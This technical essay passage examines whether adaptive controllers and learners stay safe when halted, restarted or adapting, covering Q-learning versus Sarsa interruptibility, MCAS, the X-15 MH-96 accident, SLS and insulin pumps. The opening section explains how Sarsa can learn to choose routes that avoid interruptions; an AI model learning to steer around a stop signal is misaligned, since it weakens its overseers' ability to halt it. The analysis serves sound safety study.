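Whether a learner has this property can depend on one term in its update. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table Q(s, a) of the long-term reward expected from action a in state s. After a step with reward r, leading to state s', they move the entry towards

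- r + γ·max Q(s', a') for Q-learning, where the maximum is over all possible next actions a';
- r + γ·Q(s', a') for Sarsa, where a' is the action the agent actually takes next.

The constant γ, below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best next action, so an interruption at the next step doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, the best route is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if interruptions occur at least half the time. A route that avoids the interruptions is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to choose it. Sarsa can be fixed by replacing the action taken, when computing the estimate, with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

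The idle adaptation law in the running example makes a mistake similar to Sarsa's, because it updates k with errors that occurred under another controller's commands. Hedging and the repaired Sarsa both substitute what the learner itself would have done. Unlike Sarsa, the adaptation law doesn't estimate future rewards, so a halt can make its gain wind up but cannot make it learn to avoid halts.

The theorem's conditions are hard for a physical plant to meet. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out an unrecoverable crash. The learner also has to keep exploring, so an interruption signal can't always take effect. Under one permitted schedule, the signal succeeds with probability 1 − c/log(t) at step t. With c = 1, about one signal in 14 would still fail after a million steps, which is far too many for an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search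 methods, which adjust behaviour directly without a table of values, can be made safely interruptible.

### Limits on repeated activation

A safe restart can become unsafe through repetition. El Rifai and Youcef-Toumi, in *Adaptive Control of Uncertain Dynamics at the Nano-scale* (2005), studied a controller that resets its parameters to whichever of several stored sets best predicts recent measurements. They prove that the combined size of the tracking error and the parameter error never exceeds

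initial size + N·c,

where N is the number of resets and c depends on the largest jump that a reset can cause. The bound holds for any finite number of resets, but it rises with each one.

In simulation, the controller was tested on a microcantilever, a tiny flexible beam, as an object moved towards it and away again. Resetting made the slow initial response much faster. The controller could reset every 0.4 milliseconds, but only if the error exceeded 10 nanometres, so that noise would not cause endless resets. The error threshold is a sensible precaution, though it doesn't set a value for N.

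The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of limiting the size of each activation but not the number of activations. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was not adaptive, since none of its parameters changed in flight. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees per activation to push the nose down. If the pilots trimmed the aircraft back with their switches, the system reset. Five seconds after they released the switches, it could activate again if the reading was still high.

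On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, a sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reported in its 2019 final report that MCAS activated repeatedly and the crew trimmed against it until they lost control. All 189 people on board died. According to the committee, Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots could control each activation with the control column and then trim the aircraft back fully. If pilots reverse only 2 of the 2.5 degrees of nose-down trim that each activation adds, five activations leave as much as one full, uncorrected activation.

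The MCAS redesign that the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020 compares two sensors and disables the system if they disagree. MCAS can activate once each time the nose rises too high, and it can't activate again until the readings return to normal. This condition is a form of hysteresis, and it would prevent a second activation if a sensor were stuck. The redesign also limits the total movement so pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

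An adaptive controller needs a limit on the total for the same reason. In the running example, each restart at x = 1 raised the gain only a little, but after 99 restarts it had reached 11. Projection would have stopped the gain at a chosen value, because it limits the gain itself rather than the change per restart.

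## What has happened when adaptive controllers were used on real processes?

Projection keeps a gain below a chosen limit, but the highest safe gain can change during operation. On the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, the highest safe gain fell within seconds as the aircraft descended into denser air. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, whose gain had a fixed minimum and maximum. On 15 November 1967 this aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

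### How the MH-96 set its gain

A control surface works by deflecting air, so its effect depends on dynamic pressure, which rises with air density and the square of speed. During the X-15's flights this pressure ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. The MH-96 had to find a suitable gain throughout that range without measuring the air.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains the method. A simple model calculated the rotation rate the pilot commanded with the stick, and the controller multiplied the difference between this and the measured rate by a gain. It raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, a point called the critical gain, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a set size. The controller therefore gauged how effective the control surfaces were by operating at the edge of instability.

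The running example shows why a fixed upper limit on the gain k is not enough for such a machine. Let the command act on x with effectiveness b, so that x' = x + bv, where v is the command after the two actuator lags. The loop is stable when bk is between 1 and 16.2. With b = 0.5, as in thin air, a gain of 10 makes bk 5, and the loop is stable. If b rises to 2 with the same gain, bk is 20 and the loop is unstable. If b varies by more than a factor of 16.2, no constant gain keeps the loop stable over the whole range.

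The MH-96's gain went both above and below the critical value. Pilot inputs, turbulence and electrical noise could resemble the start of an oscillation, which led the controller to lower the gain. During descent the gain could stay too high because slack in the control linkage kept small movements from reaching the control surfaces. No oscillation appeared until a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack, and by then the air was dense and the gain was still at its maximum.

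Saturation could also hide the oscillation. Suppose the electronics limit a signal to 15 units, and the controller commands a steady 20 with an oscillation of 2 on top. The output is then a constant 15. The gain changer detects no oscillation and raises the gain, which makes the loop less stable. NASA blamed this effect for two earlier flights in which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

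Once the oscillation grew, the X-15's actuators could no longer keep up with the commands. They moved the tail surfaces at up to 26 degrees per second, so at one cycle per second they could follow swings of only about 4 degrees either way. Larger movements lagged behind the commands, and the delay reduced the damping further. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in one axis could remove control in the other.

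These faults were rare enough that the system had a good reputation. It flew 65 times, and pilots rated it much better than the fixed-gain system in the other two aircraft during ballistic flight and re-entry, with little difference in other phases of flight. The adaptive gain also compensated for component failures so well that pilots usually did not notice them, which is useful in flight but removes a warning that a component has failed.

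Some problems with the MH-96 had causes other than adaptation. In 1962 Neil Armstrong unintentionally skipped off the atmosphere on the system's fourth test flight. Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025), in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*, report that an autopilot mode that held the angle of attack opposed his attempts to push the nose down, and attribute his loss of lateral control partly to the airframe's aerodynamics.

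### The flight of 15 November 1967

The flight plan called for a peak altitude of about 250,000 feet and a full schedule of experiments. One experiment used a moving probe in a wing-tip pod, which was operating on a high-altitude flight for the first time. Nobody had tested the probe for those conditions because management did not require such tests for equipment it considered non-critical. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the following sequence of events.

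| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 releases the X-15 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | The probe's motor drive begins arcing and disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:31:40 | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, overshoots the bank angles, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 10:32:28 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
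| 10:33:05 | He switches to direct control of the small rocket jets that turn the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells him he is a little high but in good shape |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin after three turns, inverted and diving at 45 degrees |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins a sustained oscillation, driving the surfaces at their maximum rate |
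| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The adaptive gain probably contributed to the accident by being first too low and then too high. The MH-96 engaged the rocket jets automatically when its gain was high, since a high gain normally meant thin air. Electrical noise lowered the gain, which could cut off the jets when the aerodynamic surfaces were almost useless. This would explain why, as Barshi and colleagues report, Adams had only intermittent control from the jets during the wing-rocking manoeuvre. After the spin, the gain was too high for the thickening air.

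Adams also had poor information. His main attitude instrument had two modes, and he had selected one that pilots used only occasionally. When he took over the jets, his inputs were consistent with reading the instrument as if it were in its normal mode, and he did not correct the yaw error. All telemetry became erratic a minute after release, which gave the ground controllers evidence of trouble, but they kept reassuring him. Two seconds after he first reported a spin, they told him to retract an experiment and turn on a camera.

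*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) places the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5. After recovering from the spin, Adams was in an inverted dive from which he might have pulled out, but the oscillation prevented him from doing so. The loads it produced destroyed the aircraft 17 seconds later.

The MH-96's gain stayed below its maximum throughout, so the controller satisfied the formal definition of bounded adaptation. But in dense air that maximum was above the critical gain, and in the end the actuators' limits were the main bound on the motion.

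### Two reconstructions of the accident

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees in heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and entered a spinning dive, while the gain oscillated. These events resemble the accident, but NASA's later review identified a different cause from the one simulated.

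| | Dydek and colleagues | Barshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the electrical fault | One surface permanently loses most of its effect | Control is unreliable for 2 minutes 46 seconds |
| Start of the yaw drift | The asymmetric fault | The wing-rocking manoeuvre |
| Spin | The simulated aircraft does not recover | The aircraft recovers before the fatal oscillation |
| What might have prevented the loss | An adaptive controller with a stability proof | An early abort; disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillation |

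NASA's later reconstruction deserves more weight on what caused the crash. It used reconstructed flight data, including a time history of the MH-96's gains, while Dydek and colleagues wrote that recorded flight data were not available and worked from an account based on radio transcripts. NASA's reconstruction also accounts for the recovery from the spin, which the simulation could not reproduce. This matters because the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft began only after that recovery.

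The simulation is more useful as a test of a specific fault. Its replacement controller combines a baseline with gains scheduled for ten points along the planned path, an adaptive term with bounded parameters, and a correction that prevents actuator saturation from affecting adaptation. It completed the flight with the same 80% loss of effectiveness, which left the damaged surface with the equivalent of 6 degrees of movement either way instead of 30. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) developed this comparison further.

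The 2008 study claims that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but it simulated only one fault on one planned path, which cannot support that claim. The new controller also used measurements of more states than the MH-96 and had a better baseline. The study did not test that baseline without adaptation, so the improvement cannot be credited to adaptation alone.

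The judgement about disengaging the MH-96 is well founded with respect to the oscillation, because the controller was driving it. Adams was supposed to disengage the controller when he switched to the left-hand stick, 92 seconds before the oscillation began, but Barshi and colleagues find that he apparently forgot. They describe his workload at that point as extremely high, and a halt is weak protection if it depends on a busy pilot remembering it.

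Disengagement might not have saved the aircraft, however. The designers gave the MH-96 duplicate channels because, as NASA explained, a re-entry from high altitude without artificial damping was unlikely to succeed. A better halt would have stopped the gain from adapting while leaving some damping in place. The system's parallel fixed-gain channels could do this, as their gains were adequate for emergencies and below the critical value at all but the highest dynamic pressures. On the system's first flight, in December 1961, the pilot had selected the fixed-gain mode in yaw after an oscillation of about ten cycles per second appeared.

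### Neural networks on an F-15

Four decades later, NASA tested adaptive control on an aircraft with a controlled failure, and the aircraft could be switched back to a conventional controller. The aircraft, a modified F-15, had a neural network that adjusted the flight controls when the aircraft responded differently from an onboard model. To imitate damage, the software locked one of the two horizontal tail surfaces in place. These surfaces normally move together to control pitch and in opposite directions to help control roll, so with one stuck, a pitch command also rolls the aircraft.

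John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved an aircraft's pitch response, but that in formation flying the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll. In such an oscillation, the pilot's corrections come so late that they reinforce the motion they are meant to stop.

Continued manoeuvring kept changing the network's correction, so the pilot had to control an aircraft whose response was still changing. The stability proofs assume that the pilot's command does not depend on what the controller does. In formation flying it does, because the pilot watches the other aircraft and changes the command in response to every error. The pilot and the network are then both learning in the same loop, and a proof that covers only the network gives little assurance that the combination is stable.

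The adaptation law included error-weighted leakage to keep the network's parameters from growing, but the undesirable roll behaviour could occur without large parameters. NASA later flew a revised adaptive controller designed to reduce pilot-induced oscillation. With simulated surface failures, it performed better than both the earlier network and the controller without adaptation. Adapting during flight therefore does not inevitably produce the first design's mixed results, although both programmes relied partly on a test pilot who could disengage the system for safety.

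### Adaptive augmenting control on the Space Launch System

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for its Artemis Moon missions, uses adaptation much more cautiously than the X-15 did. Jeb Orr, who gave the lecture *NASA's First Hypersonic Research Aircraft*, was technical lead of the 2014 X-15 review and is also a flight control specialist for SLS.

A large rocket is difficult to control because it is aerodynamically unstable, flexible and full of sloshing propellant. Too little gain lets it tip over, and too much excites bending. SLS has a conventional controller whose gains follow a schedule set before flight. Adaptive augmenting control multiplies that controller's command by a single number k, normally 1. Its developers, among them Orr and Tannen VanZwieten, designed it to do no harm when the conventional design is working, raise the gain when the rocket tracks poorly, and lower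 it when the controller excites unwanted oscillation.

Three terms pursue these aims. A simplified law with the limits of the early design, 0.5 and 2, is

k' = a·e²·(2 − k) − c·y·(k − 0.5) − β(k − 1).

Here e is the difference between the rocket's motion and a reference model's, and y measures the strength of high-frequency oscillation in the command. Tracking error raises k, oscillation lowers it, and the last term returns it to 1. The constants a, c and β set the speed of each effect. The law keeps k between 0.5 and 2 without a separate limit, because the first term vanishes at k = 2, the second vanishes at k = 0.5, and the remaining terms cannot push k past either bound.

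If the tracking term a·e² equals β and there is no oscillation, k settles at 1.5. If the oscillation term c·y is 9β and tracking is perfect, k settles at 0.55. Once the tracking error or oscillation disappears, k returns exponentially to 1. With β = 0.1 per second, its distance from 1 halves about every 7 seconds. The return term is a form of leakage towards a known good value, and it is the main difference from the MH-96, which raised its gain whenever it detected no oscillation. On SLS, an oscillation hidden by saturation would leave k at 1 as long as the rocket tracked well.

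An oscillation large enough to spoil tracking can still give the design contradictory signals, because both terms then act on k, in opposite directions. With each term at ten times β, k settles at 1.24, which is higher than the conventional gain even though a lower one may be needed. The designer has to choose the filters and constants so that a dangerous bending oscillation affects y much more than e.

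### How to verify a gain that moves

The early limits came from a standard requirement for control systems. Gain margins of 6 and −6 decibels mean that the loop remains stable if its gain doubles or halves. A conventional controller with both margins is stable at every constant k from 0.5 to 2, so NASA can verify most of the design with established methods. It can also switch the adaptation off, which leaves k at 1 so that the conventional controller runs alone.

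The margins alone do not prove that the system stays stable while k changes. As the mass-on-a-spring example showed, switching between two stable settings can make a system unstable. The circle criterion, a test based on the plant's frequency response, can establish stability for a gain that varies arbitrarily fast within a given range, but it is stricter than the ordinary margins.

In the running example with two actuator lags and a baseline gain of 4, the total gain varies between 2 and 8 as k varies between 0.5 and 2. Every constant gain in that range is stable, with a wide margin at both ends, but the loop fails the circle criterion. With a baseline of 3, the total gain varies between 1.5 and 6, and the loop passes. The first design may still be stable, because the criterion allows for gain changes much faster than any adaptation law would make, but the designer needs another argument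 to show it, such as a limit on how fast k can change.

A rocket's mass and aerodynamics also change during ascent, which neither test captures fully. NASA's engineers have therefore also estimated the margins of SLS in full simulations of the ascent, raising the gain or adding delay until the simulated rocket became unstable. These simulations include the changing dynamics, but only for the trajectories and faults simulated.

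NASA tested the algorithm on an F/A-18 in late 2013, before the first SLS launch. The aircraft flew rocket-like trajectories while its software imitated the slower response of SLS. Engineers could make the simulated rocket behave normally, track badly or develop an unstable bending oscillation. The flights tested all three of the algorithm's aims, and a pilot could disengage the experiment if it went wrong, which isn't possible in the same way on a rocket. The tests showed that the algorithm worked with real sensors and actuators, but not whether the imitated faults were the ones SLS would meet.

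SLS first flew on Artemis I in November 2022 and sent an uncrewed Orion capsule towards the Moon. When the rocket behaves as expected, a good adaptive controller should do almost nothing, so such an ascent tests the do-no-harm aim but provides little evidence about whether the controller could recover if the rocket had been badly modelled. The more reliable SLS is, the longer that evidence will take to collect, so the case for the adaptive part rests mostly on analysis, simulation and tests on the F/A-18.

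### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin pumps provide experience on a larger scale, because people use them every day and the controllers routinely enter and leave automatic mode. In type 1 diabetes, the body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated system measures glucose under the skin and adjusts a pump every few minutes. The body's response is hard to model because food, exercise, illness and sleep all change how strongly insulin acts, and a dose keeps working for hours after delivery.

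Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2016, is a useful example because the manufacturer documents its transitions. The controller changes the background insulin dose every five minutes and updates its parameters once a day from the user's insulin use over the preceding days. It also has an upper limit on automatic delivery. The system is only partly automatic because the user still enters meals.

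Several conditions interrupt automatic mode:

- the sensor gives no usable data, or its reading disagrees with a finger-prick test;
- delivery has stayed at its maximum for four hours, or at its minimum for two and a half;
- glucose has stayed above 300 milligrams per decilitre for an hour, or above 250 for three hours.

The conditions on delivery resemble the test for a parameter stuck at its projection limit. If the controller has given the maximum dose for four hours and glucose is still high, either the body has changed or the insulin is not reaching it, perhaps because the tube has come loose. More adaptation would not fix a loose tube, so a person has to check.

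When sensor data are missing or insulin delivery stays extreme for too long, the pump first gives a fixed background dose, based on recent use, for up to 90 minutes. If the user does not resolve the problem, the pump returns to manual mode and uses rates that the patient and doctor have programmed. If glucose stays high for too long, it switches to manual mode directly. The fallback in the simulated artificial pancreas stopped the pump, but this one keeps delivering insulin because a lack of insulin also harms people with type 1 diabetes.

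Before the pump can return to automatic control, the sensor must be calibrated and working, and no temporary manual setting may be active. The user may have to supply a new finger-prick measurement. The pump also needs a record of how much earlier insulin is still acting. If it has lost that record, the user may have to wait up to five hours, because otherwise the controller could add a full dose to one that has not yet taken effect. A similar problem can occur on an aircraft when an adaptive controller resumes with a reference model that no longer matches the plant.

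These protections can burden users. Each exit from automatic mode brings alarms and finger-prick tests, and users may permanently switch off a controller that halts too readily. Cari Berget and colleagues followed 92 children and young adults who started on the 670G. In 2020 they reported that the system was in automatic mode for about 66% of the time in the first month and 51% in the sixth, and that 30% of the group had stopped using automatic mode by then. These figures don't show how many exits occurred, and they combine exits that the pump made with choices by the user. Medtronic relaxed several of the exit conditions in its later 780G system.

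## Do the guarantees carry over to neural networks and reinforcement learning?

The X-15's controller adapted one gain per axis, and the SLS controller adapts a single multiplier. A neural network can have thousands of adjustable parameters, called weights, and it breaks several assumptions of the classical proofs. Some guarantees survive if only part of the network adapts, or if the network can change the command only a little. Reinforcement learning is harder because its updates are based on a reward rather than a Lyapunov function.

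### Four assumptions that fail

In the running example, V' simplifies to −x² because the parameter error k − 2 multiplies a known signal, x². Slotine and Li's adaptive controller, a standard design for robot arms, relies on the same cancellation with more parameters. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) state in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* that this controller needs the arm's equations to be linear in the unknown parameters and the designer to know the form of every term. Systems with elastic joints or complicated friction rarely meet these requirements.

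The smallest useful network shows what goes wrong. Replace the command −kx with

u = −w·tanh(vx),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at ±1, and w and v are the weights.

The weight w enters linearly, but v is inside the tanh, so the terms in V' no longer cancel exactly. They leave a remainder that grows with the squares and products of the weight errors and acts like a disturbance.

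**A known model structure.** The designer of the running example knows that the plant is x' = θx + u. A network replaces this knowledge with general-purpose functions, and the designer cannot determine from the plant's physics how many are enough.

**An ideal parameter value.** The weights (w, v) and (−w, −v) give the same command, so if one is ideal, the other is too. Swapping two hidden units also leaves the command unchanged. Together, these symmetries give a layer of ten such units 3.7 billion equivalent settings. A proof can use one of them as its target, but a point between two good settings may be useless. For example, the midpoint between (w, v) and (−w, −v) is (0, 0), where the command is always zero.

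The guarantees depend on a small approximation error over a known region. A large enough network can match any continuous function as closely as desired on a closed, bounded region, but outside that region the error can be arbitrarily large. The proof holds only if the state stays in the region, which is part of what it is supposed to establish.

Reinforcement learning also lacks the cancellation. A reinforcement learner changes its weights to raise the reward estimated from its samples, and a change that helps in common states can destabilise the plant in rare ones. Earlier work on safe reinforcement learning mostly limited the average amount of constraint violation or corrected unsafe actions with barrier functions.

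### Bounded weights with an unbounded state

Suppose the weights of the small network stay at w = 3 and v = 1. The command is almost −3x near zero, so x decays. But the command cannot exceed 3 in size, and the plant's own growth is stronger than the command beyond x = 2.98. The state returns to zero from x = 2.9 but grows exponentially from x = 3.1, even though both weights are constant and the command is bounded.

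The result is worse if both weights start at zero. Neither weight then has any influence on the command, so a law that changes each weight according to its influence never moves either of them. The weights stay at zero, and are therefore bounded, but x grows from any starting point except zero.

Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and block negative ones. Their output never levels off, so even the command has no bound. A chain of three weights, each limited to 3, can have a gain of 27, and one hidden layer of 64 units with the same weight limit can have a gain of 576. Both exceed the gain of 16.2 that destabilises the plant with two actuator lags. Limiting individual weights is therefore a poor substitute for limiting the command, and even a limit on the command does not by itself bound the state.

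### Adapting the weights under a Lyapunov-derived law

The classical method carries over best when the hidden layer is fixed and only the output weights adapt, because the output weights enter linearly. Let the plant be x' = f(x) + u, with f unknown, and let φ(x) be the list of hidden-unit outputs. Suppose some ideal weights W give

f(x) = W·φ(x) + ε(x),

where the error ε is at most 0.2 as long as |x| is at most 2. The controller uses its estimate Ŵ:

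u = −x − Ŵ·φ(x), Ŵ' = γ·x·φ(x).

With V = x²/2 + |Ŵ − W|²/(2γ), the terms in Ŵ − W cancel and leave

V' = −x² + εx.

A neural network's approximation error has the same effect as the disturbance in the running example, so it can cause parameter drift even if no outside disturbance acts on the plant. The remedies are again a dead zone, leakage or projection.

Projection also breaks the circularity about the region. If it keeps Ŵ within a distance B of W, V can rise only while |x| is below 0.2. It follows that x² never exceeds

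(the larger of |x(0)| and 0.2)² + B²/γ.

If this number is below 4, the state can't leave the region where the approximation is good, which completes the proof. From x(0) = 1, the adaptation rate γ has to be above 8.3 when B = 5 and above 33 when B = 10. If every weight may be wrong by the same amount, B² is proportional to the number of weights, so a wider network needs faster adaptation. Actuator lags limit how fast adaptation can safely be.

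When the hidden weights adapt too, the proof has to bound the remainder as an additional disturbance. It can still show that everything stays bounded, but with looser bounds. The theorem for pseudo-control hedging with a one-hidden-layer network is one such result that covers more than the output weights.

The flight evidence for this approach is the F-15's network, with its mixed results.

### Freezing the policy and limiting the correction

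A large network trained by reinforcement learning has no useful Lyapunov function to start from. One response is to freeze the trained policy, which maps states to commands, and let a small adaptive part add a limited correction during operation. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) do this for walking and wheeled robots in *Residual Control for Fast Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*. In their controller, a fixed layer of random-looking features feeds two sets of adaptive output weights, one fast and one slow. Both sets change in proportion to the error times the feature, as in the law above, and both decay, which is a form of leakage.

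What they call the stability alignment gate decides how much of the correction reaches the motors. It applies four conditions:

- the correction as a whole, and its part at each joint, stay below fixed limits;
- if the correction points against the frozen policy's command, the gate weakens it;
- the correction gains authority only after a smoothed measure of performance has stayed low;
- its gains rise while errors persist and fall as performance recovers.

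The theory uses only the first condition. Jayasinghe and colleagues assume that the frozen policy remains input-to-state stable after the plant changes, meaning that a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded deviation. The correction is bounded, so its effect is too. The same argument would hold if the correction were bounded random noise. It shows that adaptation can do only limited harm to a policy that would have remained stable without it, provided the deviation stays small enough for the assumption to apply.

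In the running example, let the frozen policy be u = −2x and limit the correction to 0.5. When the plant's coefficient is 1, even the worst correction leaves x within 0.5 of zero. If the coefficient rises to 1.5, the worst correction leaves x within 1 of zero. If it rises to 2.5, the frozen policy no longer stabilises the plant, and beyond x = 1 the permitted correction is too weak to bring x back.

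The measured results come from simulation. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, and at step 500 the robot's mass, friction or actuator strength changed without warning. The main tests covered 18 conditions with 30 runs each on the Go1, a four-legged robot. Recovery time is the number of steps after the change until the smoothed reward regains half of what it lost, and a value of 4,500 means it did not do so before the run ended.

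| Change on the Go1 | Frozen policy alone | With gated correction | With model-reference adaptation | With recursive least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% more mass | 1,950 | 168 | 2,929 | 2,553 |
| 2.1 times the friction | 4,500 | 173 | 4,361 | 4,102 |
| Actuators at 76% strength | 4,500 | 3,962 | 2,442 | 2,230 |

The first two rows are impressive, but the third contradicts the paper's statement that its method consistently recovers fastest. The two classical methods recovered sooner there, perhaps partly because a run that loses more reward has a lower halfway mark to reach. However, they earned less total reward than the frozen policy alone, while the gated correction earned 41% more than the frozen policy.

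Recovery time fell by an average of 87% for the Go1, 48% for the two-legged Cassie, 30% for the humanoid H1 and 20% for the wheeled Scout. The abstract gives the 87% as an average, but the introduction describes it as a maximum, which can't be right because the friction row gives a 96% reduction.

Jayasinghe and colleagues also removed parts of the design one at a time in the test with extra mass. Without the check on direction, recovery took 3,367 steps, longer than with no correction. Without the filter that picks out sudden changes, it took 1,127. The other removals lengthened recovery by at most about 100 steps. Total reward fell by only 2% even in the worst case, so recovery time exaggerates the practical difference. They don't report removing the limit on size, the one condition the theory depends on.

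The check on direction can weaken a useful correction, and these tests hardly cover the cases where it would. When a robot becomes heavier or its motors weaker, more of the same command usually helps. If an actuator became stronger than expected, the right correction would oppose the frozen policy, and the gate would weaken that correction. The Scout's tests with reduced friction are the closest to this case. The group demonstrated the method physically only on the Scout, and the paper gives no measurements from that demonstration.

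### Learning the Lyapunov function

Cirrincione and Fagiolini keep a classical adaptive controller, add a correction trained by reinforcement learning, and learn a Lyapunov function to filter the result. At each step the filter replaces the proposed torque with the nearest one that satisfies

V' + αV ≤ 0,

so that V falls at least exponentially. This learned Lyapunov shielding resembles a barrier filter, except that it requires progress towards the goal as well as avoidance of a limit. For the running example with V = x²/2 and α = 1, the condition for positive x is u ≤ −1.5x. If the learner proposes zero at x = 1, the filter applies −1.5.

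The network represents V as xᵀ(LLᵀ + cI)x, where x is now the whole list of state variables, L is a matrix the network computes from x, and c is a small positive constant. This makes V positive everywhere except at x = 0, whatever the network has learned, but it isn't enough to make V a Lyapunov function.

Take a mass with position p and velocity w, pushed by a command u, so that p' = w and w' = u. The function p² + w² is positive away from the origin, but when the mass is at rest with p ≠ 0, its rate of change is zero for every command, so no filter can make it fall there. The function V = p² + pw + w² works better. The command has no effect on V' when p = −2w, but V' = −V on that line, so the filter has a solution everywhere for any α up to 1.

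Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove the general version, that the filter has a solution everywhere if and only if V already falls fast enough at every state where the command does not affect V. V decays exponentially if this condition holds throughout a region, the state stays in that region, and the model is exact. A second theorem allows for an imperfect model by adding a margin to the condition, equal to the steepest slope of V times the largest model error.

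These theorems do not fit the task in the experiments. The state in V includes the joint angles as well as the tracking error. Exponential decay would bring both to zero, but the arm is supposed to follow a reference that keeps swinging. At least one condition of the theorem must therefore fail in every sufficiently long run.

All the tests were simulations. The main one used a two-joint arm carrying loads of up to 1.5 kilograms, with five runs for each load and friction level. The table gives the root-mean-square tracking error in radians for six of the eight loads, with the classical controller first and the learned one second.

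| Load | Normal friction | Five times the friction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0.50 / 22.1 | 0.47 / 0.58 |
| 0.2 kg | 0.42 / 3.60 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| 0.4 kg | 0.42 / 0.19 | 0.41 / 0.21 |
| 0.6 kg | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.45 / 0.39 |
| 1.0 kg | 0.58 / 0.72 | 0.54 / 0.75 |
| 1.5 kg | 0.69 / 0.88 | 0.65 / 0.86 |

The learned controller did better than the classical controller in 3 of the 16 conditions. The paper's text claims a 32% improvement at 0.2 kilograms with high friction, but its table shows an error more than twice the classical controller's in that condition. The paper explains the good result at 0.4 kilograms by calling that load the centre of the training distribution, but the five training loads average 0.74 kilograms.

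Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace the 22-radian error, which is three and a half turns of a joint, partly to the filter, which divides by the squared strength of the command's influence on V. Where that influence is nearly zero, a tiny violation of the condition produces a very large torque. The learned correction was limited to 10 newton-metres and the network for V had bounded weights, but the torque added by the filter had no limit. A margin for model error makes this worse. In the running example, a margin of 0.01 changes the condition to u ≤ −1.5x − 0.01/x, which requires a command of about −10 or lower at x = 0.001. Switching the filter off near states where the command has almost no influence on V reduced the instability in the arm but did not remove it.

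In a separate comparison at 0.4 kilograms, the learned function improved tracking by 41% with normal friction and 24% with high friction. Adding a margin for model error made tracking worse than with the classical controller. The best results therefore came without the margin, a configuration that the theorem for imperfect models does not cover.

On a simulated seven-joint arm, the learned controller's tracking error was 1.7% larger than that of a classical controller with an exact model. Restarting training from an earlier V gave worse results, because that V had adapted to the earlier policy and the filter kept resisting departures from it. Nine changes to the reward or test conditions made almost no difference. Cirrincione and Fagiolini advise learning V from scratch whenever the task changes, which would be difficult for a controller that has to keep running while it learns.

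### Was the function verified or only fitted?

The decrease condition was only fitted. Training penalised violations at sampled states, some of them chosen to make violations likely, and tolerated a certain average violation. Jimenez Rodriguez (2026) states in *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control* that the guarantee follows if the condition holds throughout the relevant region. Satisfying it at the sampled states is not enough to establish the guarantee.

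Samples can support a proof if the condition holds by a margin at each of them and cannot change much between neighbouring samples. The number of samples needed grows very fast with the number of state variables. Under Cirrincione and Fagiolini's bound, halving the allowance for unsampled states requires about 4,000 times as many samples for the two-joint arm, which has 10 variables, and 137 billion times as many for the seven-joint arm, which has 35. They call the bound vacuous above ten dimensions and list a verified region as an open problem.

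The bound also wrongly adds the allowance to the average sampled violation instead of the largest. With enough samples the allowance disappears, so the bound would require the worst violation in the region to equal the average one.

Verification is possible for smaller problems. To show that a plant never leaves a set, it is enough to check a condition on the set's boundary. The thesis by Jimenez Rodriguez samples the boundary and then verifies that the condition holds between the samples. It applies this method to a model of a self-balancing vehicle whose parameters may each be wrong by 2%. The thesis also reports hardware experiments with a different method, in which a hopping robot made over three thousand hops across stairs, ramps and narrow bridges. These experiments are good evidence that a learned policy can work on a real machine, but they don't verify a Lyapunov function for that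 policy.

| Response | What the proofs establish | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weights adapt under a Lyapunov-derived law | State and weights stay bounded, if the state provably stays where the network approximates well | Flown on the F-15, with mixed results |
| Frozen policy with a limited correction | Deviation stays bounded, if the frozen policy tolerates the change | Usually faster recovery in simulation; an unmeasured demonstration on hardware |
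| Learned Lyapunov function as a filter | Exponential decay, if the function and model are right throughout the region | Better in 3 of 16 simulated conditions on the main arm; no hardware |

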